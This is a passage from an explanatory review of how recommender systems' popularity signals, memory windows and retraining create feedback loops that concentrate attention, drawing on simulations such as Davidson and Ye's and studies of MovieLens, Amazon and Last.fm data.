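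In the simulation, however, one stance dominated at an ω of about 0.6, where none can according to the calculation. Unequal appeal probably explains most of the difference. If users like the neutral item 90% of the times they see it and every other item 70% of the time, with equal watch scores, the neutral item has a higher A and gets more likes per showing. It then climbs from an even start to dominance at any ω above about 0.57, even without a lucky streak. At 0.6 it ends with about 85% of likes. Persuasion helps it further, because users who watch neutral items become more neutral and then like them more. These rates are only illustrative, so the closeness of 0.57 to the simulated threshold is weak evidence at best.

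The table also implies that a takeover is hard to undo. If an item holds 95% of likes at a weight of 0.8, lowering the weight to 0.7 reduces its share only to 87%, although a new item at that weight would need to pass 57% before it could grow to 87%. The item loses its dominance only when the weight drops below about 0.67. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems* (Zeng, Yeung and colleagues, 2015) found it in an earlier model, in which long-term use of recommendations contributed to the rise of extremely popular items. The paper supports the finding about popular items with measurements of how popularity inequality changed in real systems, but to demonstrate hysteresis, a platform would have to raise the popularity weight and then lower it again.

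### Sharper choices and more stances

The parameter α sets how strongly the system favours high scores. Unlike ω, it amplifies personal history and popularity together, so raising it can help or hurt a viral item. Davidson and Ye varied α from 2 to 20 with 21 stances, a virality weight of 0.5 and a five-step memory window.

Engagement rose with α throughout. In the mostly neutral population, opinions also spread further apart as α rose, except for a dip at α = 14, where one stance went viral in some of the runs. In one such run, the system recommended a wide range of stances until about step 800 and then showed everyone the stance at 0.1. That stance finished with over 100,000 more likes than any other. The last 200 steps contained only 100,000 recommendations, so the stance was probably ahead before it took over.

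In an example with α = 18, no stance took over. The system kept showing users what they had already liked, and more users drifted to the extremes. The equal-appeal calculation explains only part of this. With 21 stances and ω = 0.5, it predicts that an item can dominate at any α above about 11. It leaves out the personal differences that a high α magnifies, so it doesn't explain why dominance disappears again at 18.

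Some runs without a takeover might have had one if they had lasted longer. Davidson and Ye chose 1,000 steps because the system had mostly stopped fluctuating by then in preliminary trials, but at α = 14 one stance took over only at step 800.

The number of stances mattered as much as either weight. For these runs, ω was 0.5 and α was 7.

| Stances available | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 (both extreme) | Likes and watch rates above 90%; users moved to opposite extremes |
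| 3 to 9 | One stance usually went viral, the neutral one if it was available; opinions converged |
| 11 | The neutral stance led, but with only 21% of likes in an example run |
| 21 or more | Users received items close to their own views; opinions changed little |

More stances make a takeover harder for two reasons. When likes are split evenly, each item starts with a smaller share, and users are more likely to have an alternative close to their own opinion. The equal-appeal calculation includes only the first effect. At α = 7, it gives a minimum virality weight for a dominant item of 0.39 with three stances, 0.67 with 11 and 0.79 with 21.

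The parameter k is the number of stances, not the size of a platform's catalogue. A stance covers every video that takes the same position, so a million videos on one question might amount to five stances or fifty, depending on how finely viewers distinguish them. Because the threshold depends so heavily on k, an engineer could not apply the value of 0.5 to a real feed.

### Does a viral winner bring people together?

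Davidson and Ye conclude that viral content reduced both polarisation and radicalisation. They measure polarisation as twice the average distance between users' opinions and the mean opinion, and radicalisation as the average squared opinion. Both rose when ω was below 0.5, especially in the mostly neutral population, and fell substantially when it was above 0.5. This result depends on several features of the model.

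In a short conference paper, *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System*, Davidson and Ye report that viral content always had a neutral or nearly neutral stance. They would expect an extreme viral item to radicalise users, and their equations support this. A user who started at −0.6 and saw only items at stance 1 would cross to the positive side after five viewings and end up at about 0.84. If everyone had that feed, radicalisation would rise sharply, but measured polarisation would fall because all users would finish near the same extreme. Within this model, showing everyone the same stance is therefore enough to lower polarisation, but that stance has to be moderate for radicalisation to fall too.

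The size of the effect depends on how easily users change their minds. In the main setting, a user who saw only neutral items would end up with an opinion 18% as strong as their original one. With less persuadable users, it would be 89% as strong. Davidson and Ye found similar patterns in both versions, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Items that go viral in practice may not always be neutral. Davidson and Ye point to inoffensive memes and jokes, which are certainly common, but Van Bavel's *psychology of virality* describes a "paradox of virality" in which widely shared content is often not widely liked. This cannot happen in Davidson and Ye's model, because likes are the only route to popularity. A platform that counts shares or comments might promote an item that many users dislike.

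Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026), in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, simulated a system in which the winner was close to random. They gave 10,000 users feeds with room for ten posts. In the version modelled on TikTok, every new post went to everyone, and ranking by reshares let posts that arrived before the feeds were full shut out nearly all later ones. Quality was scored from −1 to 1, and its average, weighted by exposure, ranged from −0.24 to 0.44 across ten runs with identical settings. When feeds showed the newest posts first, the runs differed by at most 0.08.

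The same ranking slightly improved quality in networks modelled on Twitter and Facebook, where a post had to pass through users who reshared only what met their standards. It had no detectable effect in a Reddit-like structure of separate communities, but this is weak evidence because the simulation had only 2,000 community memberships for 10,000 users, so at least 8,000 users belonged to no community. The TikTok-like result is also limited because each user was active only about once per run on average, which left little time for better posts to catch up.

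Dasaratha and He (2022), in *Learning from Viral Information*, found a threshold in a model where users arrive one at a time and try to learn which of two claims is true. Each user contributes a news story that is more likely to be right than wrong, sees a sample of earlier stories and endorses some of them. The system draws each story in the sample by popularity with probability λ, and otherwise at random, so λ acts as a virality weight. Users are fully rational, want to endorse true stories and know how the system selects stories.

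Below a critical value of λ, giving virality more weight makes the feed more accurate, because a story's popularity carries information about what many earlier users saw. At the critical value, a second outcome becomes possible, in which most of the stories users see are false. False stories that gain endorsements early lead later users to wrong beliefs, and those users then endorse more false stories. The probability of this outcome jumps from zero to a positive value at the threshold, so average accuracy drops suddenly. Both models have a tipping point, but in Dasaratha and He's, users above it can agree on something false, so agreement alone is a poor measure of whether virality has helped.

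The depolarising result also depends on the same item going viral among all users. Davidson and Ye's popularity signal pools likes from all users, and they saw different items go viral in different groups only in runs with just two stances. They suggest that collaborative filtering could produce that outcome. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied a ranking with separate popularity scores for left, centre and right users. A click added 1 to an article's score, and a click followed by a "highlight", which stands for a like or a share, added 1 + η. With full personalisation, each user's ranking counted only clicks from their own group.

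In an initial experiment, participants with more extreme views highlighted articles more often, so rewarding highlights gives those users extra influence. In the strongest setting that D'Ignazi and colleagues simulated (η = 100), one highlighted click counted as much as 101 ordinary ones. The articles that extreme users preferred rose in the ranking, and more moderate users on the same side then clicked them more. In a second experiment, participants' clicks and highlights reordered the list for later participants. This experiment confirmed that strong personalisation combined with a strong highlight reward made news consumption more extreme and more polarised than a ranking with neither.

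This is the most direct evidence against the idea that popularity ranking moderates a divided audience, because it includes real people's choices. However, the experiment changed personalisation and the highlight reward together, so only the simulations separate their effects. The experiment also measured clicks, whereas Davidson and Ye's result concerns simulated users' beliefs.

Users can't leave in Davidson and Ye's model, either. In the model of Shashidhar and colleagues, they can. If its two groups of users differ only in taste and size, the system tips towards the majority once the majority's share of the audience exceeds 1/(1 + s), where s measures how similar the groups' tastes are, from just above 0 (almost nothing in common) to 1 (identical). That threshold is about 67% of users at s = 0.5 and about 53% at s = 0.9. A platform that lost its minority this way could look less polarised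 even though nobody had changed their mind.

Finally, a user in Davidson and Ye's simulation can see the winning stance hundreds of times and still like it as readily as before. Real users' attention usually moves on. Sangiorgio, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) analysed Facebook and YouTube content from more than a thousand European-language news outlets between 2018 and 2023, and found that most viral posts did not significantly raise engagement and rarely led to sustained growth. When a viral post followed a long period of growth, it was usually the final burst. These data track each outlet's engagement after a hit, so they don't rule out a position staying popular through a succession of new videos. But they give little support to the idea that one viral success keeps an audience's attention long enough to reshape its opinions.

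## What does the length of the signal's memory change?

How long a popular item stays at the top of a popularity ranking depends partly on how long the ranking counts each like. Rankings on real sites usually cover a set period, such as an hour, a week or a month, according to *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (2022). But researchers who use popularity as a baseline in offline tests often count every interaction in their dataset.

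### Three ways to count likes

A cumulative count adds up all the likes an item has ever received. A sliding window adds up only the likes from the last δ days. Exponential decay counts every like but gives older ones less weight. If L(s) is the number of likes on day s, the signals at the end of day t are:

- cumulative count: L(1) + L(2) + … + L(t)
- sliding window: L(t − δ + 1) + … + L(t)
- exponential decay: the sum, over all days s up to t, of L(s) × 2^(−(t − s)/h)

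The half-life, h, is the time it takes a like to lose half its weight. With a half-life of two days, a like from today counts as 1, one from two days ago as 0.5 and one from a week ago as 0.09. The decaying signal is easy to maintain, because the platform only has to multiply yesterday's value by 2^(−1/h) and add today's likes.

A window removes a like all at once, and an item with no likes inside the window scores zero. *Local Popularity and Time in top-N Recommendation* (Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues, 2018) avoids windows because they can leave too few items to choose from. It instead uses exponential decay with a half-life of about 139 days, and recommends films and toys by their popularity among users with similar histories.

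Suppose item A gets 1,000 likes on its first day and 20 a day after that, while item B gets 60 a day throughout. By cumulative count, B overtakes A on day 25, with 1,500 likes to 1,480. With a seven-day window, B overtakes A on day 8, when A's first day drops out and leaves A with 140 likes to B's 420. With a two-day half-life, where a like loses half its weight every two days, B overtakes A on day 7 by a very small margin.

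This assumes that A's rank doesn't affect its likes. In a ranked list, A would get more likes while it was on top. If first place doubles an item's daily likes, A gets 40 a day for as long as it leads, and B still gets 60 from second place.

| Popularity signal | B overtakes if rank has no effect | B overtakes if first place doubles likes |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative count | Day 25 | Day 49 |
| Seven-day window | Day 8 | Day 8 |
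| Two-day half-life | Day 7 | Day 9 |

The feedback loop nearly doubles the time B takes to overtake A under the cumulative count and hardly changes it under the other two signals. But if first place brought 3.5 times as many likes as second, A would get 70 likes a day in first place, more than B would get in second. B would then never overtake A under any of the three signals, except by luck. Shortening the memory removes the advantage A gained on its first day, but A still benefits from its current position.

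### Item age and training data

Two other time limits are easy to confuse with the popularity signal's memory. One is a limit on the age of the items, such as the 72 hours for which a post could appear in Morini and colleagues' simulation. A three-year-old song that suddenly got 10,000 likes could top a ranking based on the past day's likes, but a 72-hour age limit would still exclude it.

The other is the span of data that a platform uses to train its prediction model. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind YouTube Music's homepage, which trains continuously on the past four weeks of data. A 30-year-old album can still appear there, but a click from five weeks ago no longer contributes directly to training. A song released within the past week has data from only the last few days of those four weeks, so if every day counts equally, established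 songs supply far more of the training examples.

How often a system retrains is a separate choice from how far back its data goes. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) reports simulations in which repeated retraining on all past data made users' behaviour more alike than training once did. Each retraining used choices that earlier recommendations had influenced.

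### What a short memory costs

A signal with a short memory contains fewer likes, so chance affects it more. Suppose one item averages 60 likes a day and another averages 50, with ordinary random variation. A one-day window puts the less popular item ahead about 17% of the time, while a seven-day window does so less than 1% of the time.

A short memory also makes it easier for a burst of likes to carry an item to the top, whether the burst comes from real interest, a news event or paid accounts. An item that has received 60 likes a day for a year has 21,900 in total. If the ranking counts only the last day's likes, a newcomer can pass that item with 61, although it has to keep getting that many each day to stay ahead.

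Forgetting also weakens an early lead. *Pólya urn with memory kernel and asymptotic behaviors of autocorrelation function* (Mori, Hisakado and Nakayama, 2021) compares versions of the Pólya urn that weight past draws differently. If two equally good videos start with one like each and the count is cumulative, the advantage of getting the first new like never fades.

With a sliding window or exponential decay, the first like's advantage does fade, but much more slowly than the weight of the likes themselves. By the paper's formula, if a like loses half its weight after ten further likes, the first like's advantage takes about 87 further likes to halve. If a like takes 100 further likes to lose half its weight, the advantage takes about 7,400, so making the memory ten times as long makes the advantage last more than 80 times as long. The advantage outlasts the first like's own weight because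 that like helped produce later likes, which helped produce others.

Decay can also be too slow to erase the advantage. If a like's weight is proportional to its age raised to the power −γ, part of the first like's influence remains forever when γ is below 1, but all of it eventually disappears when γ is above 1.

One video can be far ahead at a given moment even if its lead later fades. In an approximation that Mori and colleagues use for the sliding window, every split of recent likes between the two videos, from 0–100 to 100–0, is equally likely at a given moment. Forgetting affects how long one video stays ahead much more than how far ahead it is. The videos' starting likes never expire in this model, so the trailing video always has a chance to recover. Ravazzi and colleagues' model without quality has no such permanent minimum, and a signal that covers only the latest step leads to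 a monopoly there.

Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, compared a very long memory with a very short one in an experiment with 1,518 people. Participants recommended stories from a list of 100 science articles and never saw how many votes a story had. One condition ordered the stories by total votes, and another put the story with the most recent vote first, regardless of its total. A group that saw the stories in random order provided an estimate of each story's appeal, and other groups saw a fixed order. Lerman and Hogg ran each vote-based order twice, with different people.

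When total votes set the order, it almost stopped changing after about 50 people. For the most appealing quarter of the stories, votes in the two runs were not significantly correlated. When the latest vote set the order, votes followed appeal more closely and were more similar across the two runs.

The long memory of the total-vote order made it better at showing people good stories, although the latest-vote order was better at finding out which stories were good. Under total votes, stories from the most appealing fifth filled at least 40% of the first 20 places for most people. Most people saw fewer of them there under the latest-vote order. Each list had only 174 to 286 users. The stories also did not go out of date, so the experiment does not show how either order would handle a constant supply of new items.

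### A one-step memory in Davidson and Ye's simulation

In Davidson and Ye's simulation, the shortest memory had the opposite effect. They varied the memory window from one step to all 1,000, along with the virality weight, and recorded the top stance's share of all likes in each run.

With a one-step memory, one stance went viral. With longer memories, the top stance's share dropped sharply, and the longer the memory, the higher the virality weight had to be for a stance to take over. The results were similar for mostly neutral and already divided populations. Davidson and Ye explain the one-step result by saying the system locks onto whichever stance had the most likes in the previous step. This explanation cannot apply when the virality weight is zero, because the popularity signal then has no effect on the score.

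The result probably differs from Lerman and Hogg's because the two systems used recent votes differently. In their list, a single vote was enough to replace the top story. In the simulation, the signal compares the likes from all 500 users in the latest step, so a stance well ahead in one step is likely to be shown widely in the next.

Noise is another possible explanation, since a one-step window contains the fewest likes. The simplified calculation from the previous section, which is not Davidson and Ye's, helps to check this because it replaces random likes with their averages and keeps opinions fixed. If an item's share of likes is steady, it is the same over one step as over 500, so the length of the window affects only how quickly an item settles, not the levels at which it can settle.

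The difference in speed can be large. Suppose, as before, that users like the neutral item 90% of the times they see it and every other item 70%, with a virality weight of 0.6. The neutral item eventually gets about 85% of likes. If all items start with equal shares, it takes about 26 steps to pass 50% with a one-step memory, about 80 with a five-step memory and roughly 600 with a 50-step memory. If the memory covers the whole run, the item has only about a quarter of the likes after 1,000 steps.

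Davidson and Ye's measure makes slow takeovers look even weaker, because it adds up likes over the whole run. An item that had an equal share until step 800 and then got every like would finish with 27% of the total. A higher virality weight makes an item's share rise faster, so speed alone could explain why takeovers seemed to require more weight when the memory was longer. Some of those runs might have ended in a takeover if they had continued.

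At low virality weights, the calculation has no dominant state for an item to reach, so speed does not explain a takeover there. Near the threshold, noise can make a takeover slightly more likely. If users like 80% of what they see, chance typically moves an item's share by 1.4 percentage points with a one-step memory, compared with 0.6 points with a five-step memory. At a virality weight of 0.5, chance could not keep the neutral item in the example dominant. At 0.55, the item settles at a share of about 29% unless chance pushes it past about 51%, which is more likely when the random swings are larger.

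So noise probably lowers the threshold slightly but is not the main reason for the one-step result. Timing may be part of the reason. Each user's like rate and watch score cover everything the system has shown them, and opinions start to change with the first video. A fast signal could draw most users to one stance before their personal histories have separated them. This is a conjecture, and Davidson and Ye tested neither explanation. Repeating the runs with 50,000 users would make the random swings a tenth as large. If a one-step memory still produced a viral stance at low virality weights, noise could not be the cause.

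### When interest fades

On a news site, people lose interest in a story whether or not the ranking discounts its old votes. Wu and Huberman (2008), in *Popularity, Novelty and Attention*, measured this on the front page of Digg, a site where users voted for news stories and whose popularity peaked in the late 2000s. They modelled a story's votes from one minute to the next as

new total = old total × (1 + a × r × X)

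Here *a* depends on the story's position, *X* is random variation with an average of 1, and *r* is novelty, which starts at 1 and falls as the story ages. The position factor was 0.120 for first place and 0.106 for second. The fitted novelty factor for a story *t* minutes old was e^(−0.4 × t^0.4). By this formula, novelty halves in about four minutes, falls to 13% after an hour and is below 0.1% after a day.

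Wu and Huberman then simulated a page that held 15 stories, with a new story arriving every 20 minutes on average. Over 500,000 simulated minutes, ranking stories by newest first produced about 514,000 votes, while ranking them by most votes first produced only 355. New stories started with one vote, so under the second ranking they could never displace the original 15, which soon stopped attracting votes. The simulation exaggerates the problem because it permanently deleted the lowest-ranked story whenever a new one arrived. On a real site, a new story could collect votes elsewhere before reaching the front page.

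Newest-first won when the exponent on t was 0.4, but ranking by votes did better when novelty decayed more slowly, with an exponent below about 0.335. These exponents are not far apart in practice, since a story keeps 13% of its novelty after an hour with 0.4 and 21% with 0.335. The difference is proportionally larger after a day, when 0.07% or 1% is left. A site would therefore have to measure quite precisely how quickly interest fades to choose between the two orders, and the answer for breaking news would not apply to recipes or films.

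Multiplying a story's votes by its novelty produced about 452,000 votes, fewer than newest-first. Raising the vote total to the power 0.6 before multiplying, which reduces the total's influence, produced about 556,000, the best result of the four.

Hacker News and Reddit have used formulas of this kind. In ranking code that Hacker News released, the basic score of a post, before any penalties, was

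(points − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

A ten-hour-old post with 101 points then scores 0.45, and a two-hour-old post with 10 points scores 0.48 and ranks above it. Reddit's published "hot" formula added the base-10 logarithm of a post's net votes to its posting time, measured in units of 12.5 hours. A post therefore needed ten times as many net votes to rank level with one posted 12.5 hours later. This is equivalent to halving the value of a post's votes every 3.8 hours. Both formulas come from old code, and the sites may rank posts differently now.

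In both, the discount depends on the age of the post, not the age of the vote, so a vote cast today on a week-old post counts no more than one cast on the day it appeared. This prevents a popular post from staying at the top indefinitely, but it also makes it hard for an old post to return when it becomes relevant again. A sliding window would let it return, because recent votes count in full even on an old post.

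### How long should the memory be?

One way to choose a memory length is to test which one best predicts what users do next. In *A Re-visit of the Popularity Baseline in Recommender Systems*, Ji, Sun and Zhang (2020) did this with 20 years of film ratings from the website MovieLens. They hid each user's last rating and checked whether the film was among the ten most popular. When they measured popularity by counting all ratings in the training data, the film was in the top ten 4.6% of the time. Counting only ratings from the month before the user's last rating raised this to 8.5%, and using exponential decay over six months gave 8.4%.

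The comparison overstates the benefit of a short memory. The full count included ratings made after the user's last visit, so recommendations based on it could include films that had not come out when the user was choosing. Some of the improvement came from removing these films. A fairer test would compare a count of the last month's ratings with a count of all ratings made before the visit.

Zhou, Zeng and Wang (2014), in *Temporal effects in trend prediction*, used only data from before each forecast date to predict which items would gain the most new users over the next 30 days. The data were film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix and posts on Facebook users' walls. Weighting older data slightly less, through exponential decay, gave better predictions than a cumulative count, but too much decay made them worse. Ranking by the cumulative count identified none of the items about to enter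 the top group for the first time, because it could only select items that were already there.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a simpler score that counted recent activity in full and older activity at a reduced rate. The best rate for older activity was 2% for the films and 7% for the Facebook posts. Slower decay worked better when they predicted further ahead. These tests measure how well a signal predicts engagement. Earlier exposure may have influenced that engagement, so the signal that predicts it best does not necessarily produce the fairest ranking.

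Users can also respond to recent popularity when a site displays an all-time list. Gleeson, Cellai and colleagues (2013), in *A Simple Generative Model of Collective Online Behaviour*, studied hourly installations of 2,705 Facebook apps in the summer of 2007. Facebook showed users both an all-time ranking of apps and their friends' recent installations. Gleeson and colleagues fitted a model in which people chose apps based on either total popularity or recent installations, with each installation's influence decaying over time.

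A version of the model based only on recent installations, with a half-life of about 35 hours, matched the data well. A version based only on total installations gave the biggest apps too many users and newer apps too few. A half-life of about 3.5 hours produced a realistic final distribution of popularity but the wrong pattern of growth, so the final distribution alone would not have ruled it out. Even when all apps started equal, copying recent choices produced a few very popular apps and many unpopular ones. The model's fit does not prove that people were copying each other, since an app's own appeal or outside publicity could also have kept its recent installations high.

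Few recent studies directly test the effect of a shared popularity signal's window length. Davidson and Ye's 2025 results come from a simulation. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) addresses a related question about training data. It proposes an offline method for measuring how well retrained systems keep old patterns and how quickly they adapt to new ones.

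*Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) compares memory lengths, but for predicting each user's own future activity. On three datasets, predictions improved as the decay time rose from three hours to eight days, but totals over the whole history did worse than the eight-day version. Long memories probably did better because the predictions began five to six days after the newest usable data, when short-lived interests had passed. The study also found that short memories look better than they are when an evaluation accidentally includes information from after the prediction date. Correcting this error lowered the score of a method that used only the latest data by 13% to 17%, and the score of a long moving average by 3% to 9%.

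The closest test on a live platform was on YouTube Music, where Ranganathan and colleagues compared six changes over two weeks, with millions of daily visitors for each. One change used exponential decay to give recent days more weight in the four weeks of training data. Another raised the scores of recently released music without retraining the model. They concluded that continued training cancels out changes made only to the final scores, so a boost for recent releases can lose its effect even while it remains in place. The largest increase in engagement with new releases came from using the model's uncertainty about items to direct more attention to them, rather than from weighting recent days or boosting recent releases.

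## Why do personalised recommenders also favour popular items?

A recommender system can favour popular items even when its formula contains no popularity signal, because its model can learn popularity from the training data. Collaborative filtering spread exposure almost evenly in Morini and colleagues' simulation of random reactions, but in real data popular items get most of the interactions. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most popular 20% of items have 86.3% of the interactions in a dataset from Douban, a Chinese review site. A standard model trained on those data gave the same items more than 99.7% of the places in its recommendations, with more than 63% going to the top 0.6% of items.

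### A model with ten users

That standard model was matrix factorisation, a common form of collaborative filtering. It represents each user and item as a short list of numbers, called a vector. To score an item for a user, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Training adjusts the numbers until the scores fit past behaviour as closely as possible.

Suppose ten people have each liked at least one of four films, A, B, C and D. Six liked A and B, two liked A, C and D, one liked C and D, and Nina liked only C. The other three people who liked C all liked D too, but only two of them liked A, so D looks like the natural recommendation for Nina. Training the model minimises the total squared error between its scores and the targets, which are 1 for every like and 0 for everything else.

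| Film | Likes | Film's number in the one-number model | Nina's score, one number each | Nina's score, two numbers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| B | 6 | 0.58 | 0.13 | −0.16 |
| C | 4 | 0.22 | already liked | already liked |
| D | 3 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

If the model gives each user and film only one number, films with more likes get larger numbers. Nina's number is 0.22 and A's is 0.76, so her score for A is their product, about 0.17. Every other user's number is also positive, so everyone gets the same ranking, minus the films they have already liked. Nina's first recommendation is A. A second number for each user and film lets the model separate fans of B from fans of C and D, and it then recommends D to Nina.

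Film A has eight of the 21 likes in the data and film D has only three, so a poor fit for A adds more to the model's error than a poor fit for D. When the model has only one number for each film, its best fit is therefore close to a popularity ranking, even though nothing in the model counts likes.

Recommending a popular item is also sensible when the system knows little about a user. If an eleventh person arrives with no history, there is no better recommendation based on these data than A, which eight out of ten people liked. A user with one or two likes is only slightly easier to predict. Recommending A is reasonable for each newcomer, but a system that does this for all of them directs them all to the same film.

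### Where popularity sits in a larger model

Lin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in full-sized models. They applied singular value decomposition, a standard technique that splits a table into layers from strongest to weakest, to the table of predicted scores for every user and item. Each layer is made by multiplying one number per user by one number per item. In the four-film example, the one-number model is the first layer of the table of likes.

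They trained three kinds of model on each of three datasets and compared the first layer's item numbers with the items' popularity using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The similarity was above 0.98 in every case, and it is 0.99 for the four films. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest entries, so a value this high shows that the layer captures the most popular items, but is weaker evidence that it ranks the thousands of rare items by popularity.

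Lin and colleagues also proved a lower limit on this similarity for data in which popularity follows a power law, a common, steeply falling pattern. *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (2025) extends the result to any distribution of popularity and adds an upper limit, so in some cases the match cannot be perfect.

If the first layer mostly holds popularity, the later layers have to represent individual tastes, but models tend to have too few of these layers and to leave them too weak. Engineers keep vectors short to save memory and to stop the model from fitting noise, which leaves room for fewer layers. On film ratings from MovieLens, Lin and colleagues found that shorter vectors led to more popular recommendations, as they did for Nina. The first layer also grows fastest during training, and many later layers are still far from their final strength when training stops. Popularity bias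 was therefore worst early in training. It declined with more training but remained pronounced unless training was very long, which risks overfitting.

*Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains how individual training steps produce this result. It studies a widely used method, Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), which repeatedly takes a user, an item they have interacted with and one they haven't, and adjusts the vectors so that the first item scores higher. Each step pulls the first item's vector towards the user's, so an item with 1,000 users gets a hundred times as many pulls as one with ten.

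Training also pulls the vectors of popular items in roughly the same direction, because each has so many varied users that their average is close to the average of all users. A niche item's vector instead moves towards its own small group of users. In a model trained on MovieLens, how far an item's vector extended in the direction shared by popular items had a correlation of 0.99 with the item's popularity. Users' vectors are affected too, because the long vectors of a few popular items in someone's history can outweigh those of many niche items.

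This derivation leaves out the other half of each training step, which pushes an item the user hasn't interacted with away from that user. The omission probably doesn't change the conclusion if the system picks those items uniformly at random from the catalogue, because popular and niche items are then pushed away about equally often and the popular ones are still favoured.

### Training on its own recommendations

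Lin et al. and Liu et al. each examined models trained on a fixed dataset. A running platform instead retrains its model on recent clicks, many of which users could make only because an earlier version of the model showed them the item.

Suppose the one-number model recommends film A to Nina and she likes it, so her history is now A and C. Retraining the better, two-number model on the new data raises her score for B from −0.16 to 0.25, although she has never seen B and nobody else's likes have changed. The score rises because liking one popular film makes her history more like those of people who watch the other popular films. D is still ahead, at 0.56, but its lead over B has halved.

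Later simulations of this process build on two papers. In the first, Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among a growing set of items. Users chose based on an item's position in the list and a nearly accurate estimate of how much they would enjoy it. The study compared matrix factorisation and three other methods with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew each user's true preferences. The ideal system is an important benchmark because people with similar tastes should end up with similar histories.

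When the recommender was trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, then returned to that level. When it was retrained at every step, their choices kept growing more alike beyond that level, with no gain in enjoyment. Matrix factorisation and a method that matched items' attributes to users' tastes made users' choices about equally alike, but matrix factorisation concentrated them on fewer items.

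The system that trained once and the one that trained repeatedly also differed in other ways, which makes their results harder to compare. The system that trained once had 50 steps of data from before any recommendations, while the other had ten. It could also recommend only items that existed when it was trained, and no user took the same item twice, so its influence may have faded because it had fewer good items left to recommend. The comparison with the ideal system doesn't have this problem.

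Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from about a million real MovieLens ratings by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a model, had simulated users pick from its recommendations, with higher-ranked films more likely to be picked, and added the picks to the users' histories. They tested three methods: BPR, recommendations based on similar users, and a list of the most popular films each person had not seen. Under all three, the recommended films became more popular from round to round. The increase was steepest for BPR, which at first covered a relatively large part of the catalogue but lost much of that coverage.

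Their formula for the drift shows how slowly it begins. If the data contain D interactions, users add K more, and the recommended items are on average θ more popular than the items in the data, then the average popularity of the data rises by

θ × K / (D + K)

With a million ratings and one new film per user, each round closes about 0.6% of the gap. After 20 rounds, recommendations would account for about 11% of all the data. The formula assumes that θ is positive in every round, so it only describes how an existing bias spreads. The bias itself comes from the training process described above.

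The histories of the women in the dataset, who gave about a quarter of the ratings, moved further from their original mix of genres than the men's did. Mansoury and colleagues stress that this is a change in the system's records, because the simulation did not model changes in taste. The simulation also gave users no way to find a film on their own, which probably exaggerates the feedback loop.

### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

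Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, made the users' independence adjustable. They used purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers, covering 1,448 kinds of item, and listening records from 366 users of the music site Last.fm, covering 9,254 artists. They trained eight recommender systems on the first months of real data, then simulated 24 months, retraining each system monthly. After the first year, they retrained the systems mostly on the latest twelve months of data.

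For each choice, a simulated user took one of 20 recommended items with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose alone. The simulations used rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Users choosing alone picked from a mixture of items popular with everyone (40%), items they often bought (40%) and random unfamiliar items (20%).

Demand on Amazon generally became more concentrated as customers used recommendations more. Under one system, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient of purchases across items rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. Coffee, the top item, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86%. BPR and a neural network called DCN-V2 also concentrated demand sharply, and the overlap between customers' purchases more than doubled under all three systems.

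Much of this difference between systems existed before the loop began. In an accuracy test on the original Amazon data, SpectralCF recommended only 1.7% of the items (about 25) across all customers. DCN-V2 recommended 4% and BPR 7%, while the other five systems each recommended between 39% and 71%. The three systems that started with the narrowest recommendations also concentrated demand the most, so the choice of model probably mattered at least as much as the retraining.

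On Last.fm, by contrast, concentration changed little, and for most systems it was highest at middling adoption rates. The top artists gained almost no new listeners, and their extra plays came from existing listeners. SpectralCF, the most extreme system on Amazon, recommended 57% of the artists in the Last.fm test and left the number of listeners per artist nearly unchanged. A method that recommends items similar to those in the user's history even brought new listeners to obscure artists. An algorithm's effect on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

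Barlacchi and colleagues also offer an explanation for why some studies find that recommendations make each person's consumption more varied, while others find that they narrow it. The simulation produced both results. As an invented example, suppose a user's personal Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly they divide their consumption among the items they use, starts at 0.40 without recommendations and 0.30 with them, and both figures rise by 0.15 over two years. A comparison at the end shows more varied consumption with recommendations (0.45) than without (0.55), but tracking the user over time shows variety falling in both cases. The researchers found this pattern clearly on Last.fm and more weakly on Amazon.

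They attribute the decline over time to the feedback loop. The recommender system can't be the whole cause, because the decline also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody followed its suggestions. The simulated users created their own loop by returning to their favourites and to popular items, and by giving popularity more weight as their consumption became more uneven. The measure may also rise with time anyway. Someone who has bought five things once each has a coefficient of 0, and buying one of them again can only raise it. The evidence that recommendations made demand on Amazon more concentrated is stronger, because it compares runs that differ only in how often people followed the recommendations.

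### When users can leave

In all of these simulations, users stay however poor the recommendations are. Shashidhar and colleagues let users leave, and proved under what conditions a niche group will do so. Their system predicts from a user's features which of two groups the user belongs to, and serves that group's content. Correct predictions make members of the group more likely to return, and wrong ones less likely. The system learns faster than users change their habits.

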